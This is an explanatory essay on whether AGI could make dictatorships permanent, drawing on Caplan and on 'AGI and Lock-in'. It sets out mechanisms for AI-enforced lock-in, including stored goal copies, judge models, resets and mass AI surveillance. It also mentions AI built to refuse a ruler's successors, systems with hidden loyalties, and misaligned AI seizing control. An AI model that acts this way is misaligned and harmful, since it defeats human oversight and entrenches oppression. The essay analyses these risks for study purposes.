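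He thinks luck is the more likely explanation. Apart from defeat in war, he sees succession as the main weakness, because a new leader may not share the old one's beliefs. This is more likely when future leaders can compare their country with others. Soviet officials could see that people in the West were richer and freer, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

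Caplan's account fits the statistics on dictators' deaths better than it first appears to, because a ruler's death can change a great deal for the people even when the ruling party stays in power. The Soviet regime lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, so it counts as a survivor, but Nikita Khrushchev released most of the political prisoners within a few years.

Caplan therefore most feared technology that solves the succession problem and a world government, which would have no freer neighbours. He recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a much lower estimate because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes, since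 a regime that fell after 1,500 years would count for Caplan but would not be perpetual.

### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more detailed case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could produce lock-in, in which nobody can remove or change a regime any longer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

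The argument starts with preserving the dictator's wishes. His written instructions cannot cover every case, and his heirs will interpret them as they please. He could instead spend years explaining his wishes to an AI system and then store the system, so that it could judge cases he never imagined. The stored system need not decay, because the regime can keep several copies and trust the version most of them share. If it keeps 11 copies of a record, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage, most of them will be damaged only about once in two billion times.

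A stored judge does nothing by itself, so other AI systems have to run the country, and they must keep learning to do it well. Learning might gradually change their goals. To guard against this, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original judge, give it only the facts it needs, and ask whether it approves of what the working systems are doing. If the choice of facts might sway the answer, the regime could brief a hundred copies differently and have them vote. It could also test the working systems in simulated crises and reset them often to an earlier state.

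If loyal machines do the work of the army, the ministries and the power stations, people can no longer harm the regime by refusing to work. They could still attack it, so the regime might assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, some six times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6 per cent of today's output. They expect a world with AGI to be much richer, and they think a regime could manage with far less surveillance.

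Finally, the regime would keep copies of everything it needed in many places, so that no earthquake or fire could destroy it.

The three researchers are most confident about storage and about enforcement by a regime that already dominates the world. They are less confident that anyone can build AI with stable goals. They say their argument is about what is feasible, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would do it.

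### Which causes of collapse would remain?

A regime has to escape almost every cause of collapse to last indefinitely. Coups, protests and elections ended about three-quarters of the dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017. Suppose a regime has a 4 per cent chance of falling each year, which gives it an average life of 25 years. If AI removed three-quarters of that risk, the average would rise to 100 years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be tiny:

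0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent.

If the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is right, AI would help a dictatorship most in surviving its ruler's death. Francisco Franco of Spain chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles, and told Spaniards that everything was "tied up and well tied up". Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Franco could not know what the prince intended, but the maker of an AI successor could test it in thousands of simulated successions before it took power.

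An AI heir without ambitions would also be safer to appoint. Dictators often refuse to name a successor because he might try to take power early. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept control of the Security Council. In January 2022, Tokayev used mass protests as an opportunity to force Nazarbayev out and arrest his allies.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule, presumably because most dictators lose power before they grow old. But if AI removed the other threats to a dictator's rule, ageing would become the main one left, and a cure for it would prolong that rule by much more.

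AI would reduce a dictator's risk of being removed by coups or protests only to the extent that machines replaced human enforcers. The same is probably true of elections, since a ruler who does not fear crowds can cancel a vote or ignore the result.

AI would not remove the danger from foreign rivals unless one regime, or a group of allied ones, dominated the world. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes such dominance when it discusses enforcement. Nuclear weapons already protect some dictators from invasion, and Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009) that with them and strict internal security, Soviet communism could have lasted forever. But rivals can also harm a regime by advancing faster than it does. Japan largely gave up firearms during its long isolation, then had to rearm after American warships arrived in 1853.

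The goals of a regime's AI might change as it learns, a problem much like the one Caplan described for the regime's human heirs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime afraid of this could stop research in philosophy, or even halt technological progress, so that its AI is never exposed to ideas that might change its goals. A world government could do that, but a country with strong neighbours would have to let its AI go on learning and accept some risk that the AI's goals would change.

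A bad economy usually brings down a regime indirectly, through unpaid soldiers, angry crowds or stronger rivals. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, yet the Kim family stayed in power. AI would make soldiers and crowds less of a threat, because machines that replaced soldiers and police would not mutiny over unpaid wages. But it would not stop the country from falling behind foreign rivals, and a shortage of chips or electricity would disable the regime's automated police as well as its factories.

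Spare copies protect a regime against random damage but not against a mistake that all the copies share. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* expresses particular uncertainty about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. Similarly, Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* expects dependence on information technology to become a weakness for today's authoritarian states. AI would therefore remove many small errors but might make a rare, very large one more likely. Such an error would not necessarily free anyone. If the AI's goals were wrong from the start, *AGI and Lock-in* expects that the AI itself might end up in charge.

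Some dictatorships soften because the ruler wants them to. Caplan argued on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough" to keep it, and that Stalin in the same position would have killed a few million people and carried on. AI that obeyed Gorbachev would have carried out his reforms. To prevent them, an earlier ruler would have had to build AI that refused to obey his successors, or perhaps even him, if he later changed his mind.

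Few rulers may want an AI permanently locked to their current wishes. Suppose a dictator of 45 orders his AI never to make peace with a neighbouring country, and at 75 he wants to sign a treaty. An AI locked to his earlier wishes would treat the treaty as a fault. He could avoid this by keeping the power to change its goals, but then anyone who kidnapped, deceived or persuaded him could change them through him.

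### Replies from sceptics

Rulers and their admirers have expected permanent rule before. Hitler spoke of a thousand-year Reich, and in the 1940s the American writer James Burnham predicted lasting rule by a new class of managers. Econlib quotes George Orwell's reply that no "everlasting slave empire" would endure, and that the Soviet regime would either become democratic or perish. The regime fell 45 years later, although Orwell had also expected its policies to lead to nuclear war.

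This record is a good reason for caution, especially since Albert Speer already believed in 1946 that technology had freed dictators from depending on their subordinates. But it does not answer the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that the causes of earlier regimes' collapse, such as Hitler's defeat in war and Soviet leaders changing their minds, would be absent. To refute this argument, a sceptic has to show that one of these causes would remain, or identify a new one.

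Forecasts about millions of years are also impossible to test. Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, listed it among the weakest points of his case for the importance of this century in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". This lowers confidence in forecasts of lock-in without showing that they are wrong, and the forecast that every tyranny must fall is equally untestable. Shorter claims are easier to check, and they still matter because a regime that lasted 80 years would be permanent for most of the people born under it. Researchers can already test whether an AI system keeps to its instructions over weeks of work, and the security tests of 2026 gave mixed results at best.

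The objection that other states will have AI too does address the argument, because enforcement depends on one regime dominating the others. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones, so a single regime would struggle to get far enough ahead to do that. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also lists resistance from the rest of the world, resistance at home and technical difficulty as reasons not to think lock-in particularly likely.

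But rivalry protects people only while it lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Three dictators who feared one another's armies might build such a system to guarantee that each kept his own country. None of them would then need to conquer the world, and if no free countries remained, their subjects would have no foreign example of a freer life. But each dictator would first have to be sure that the others had not given the system a hidden loyalty, which would be hard because he can't check even his own engineers' work.
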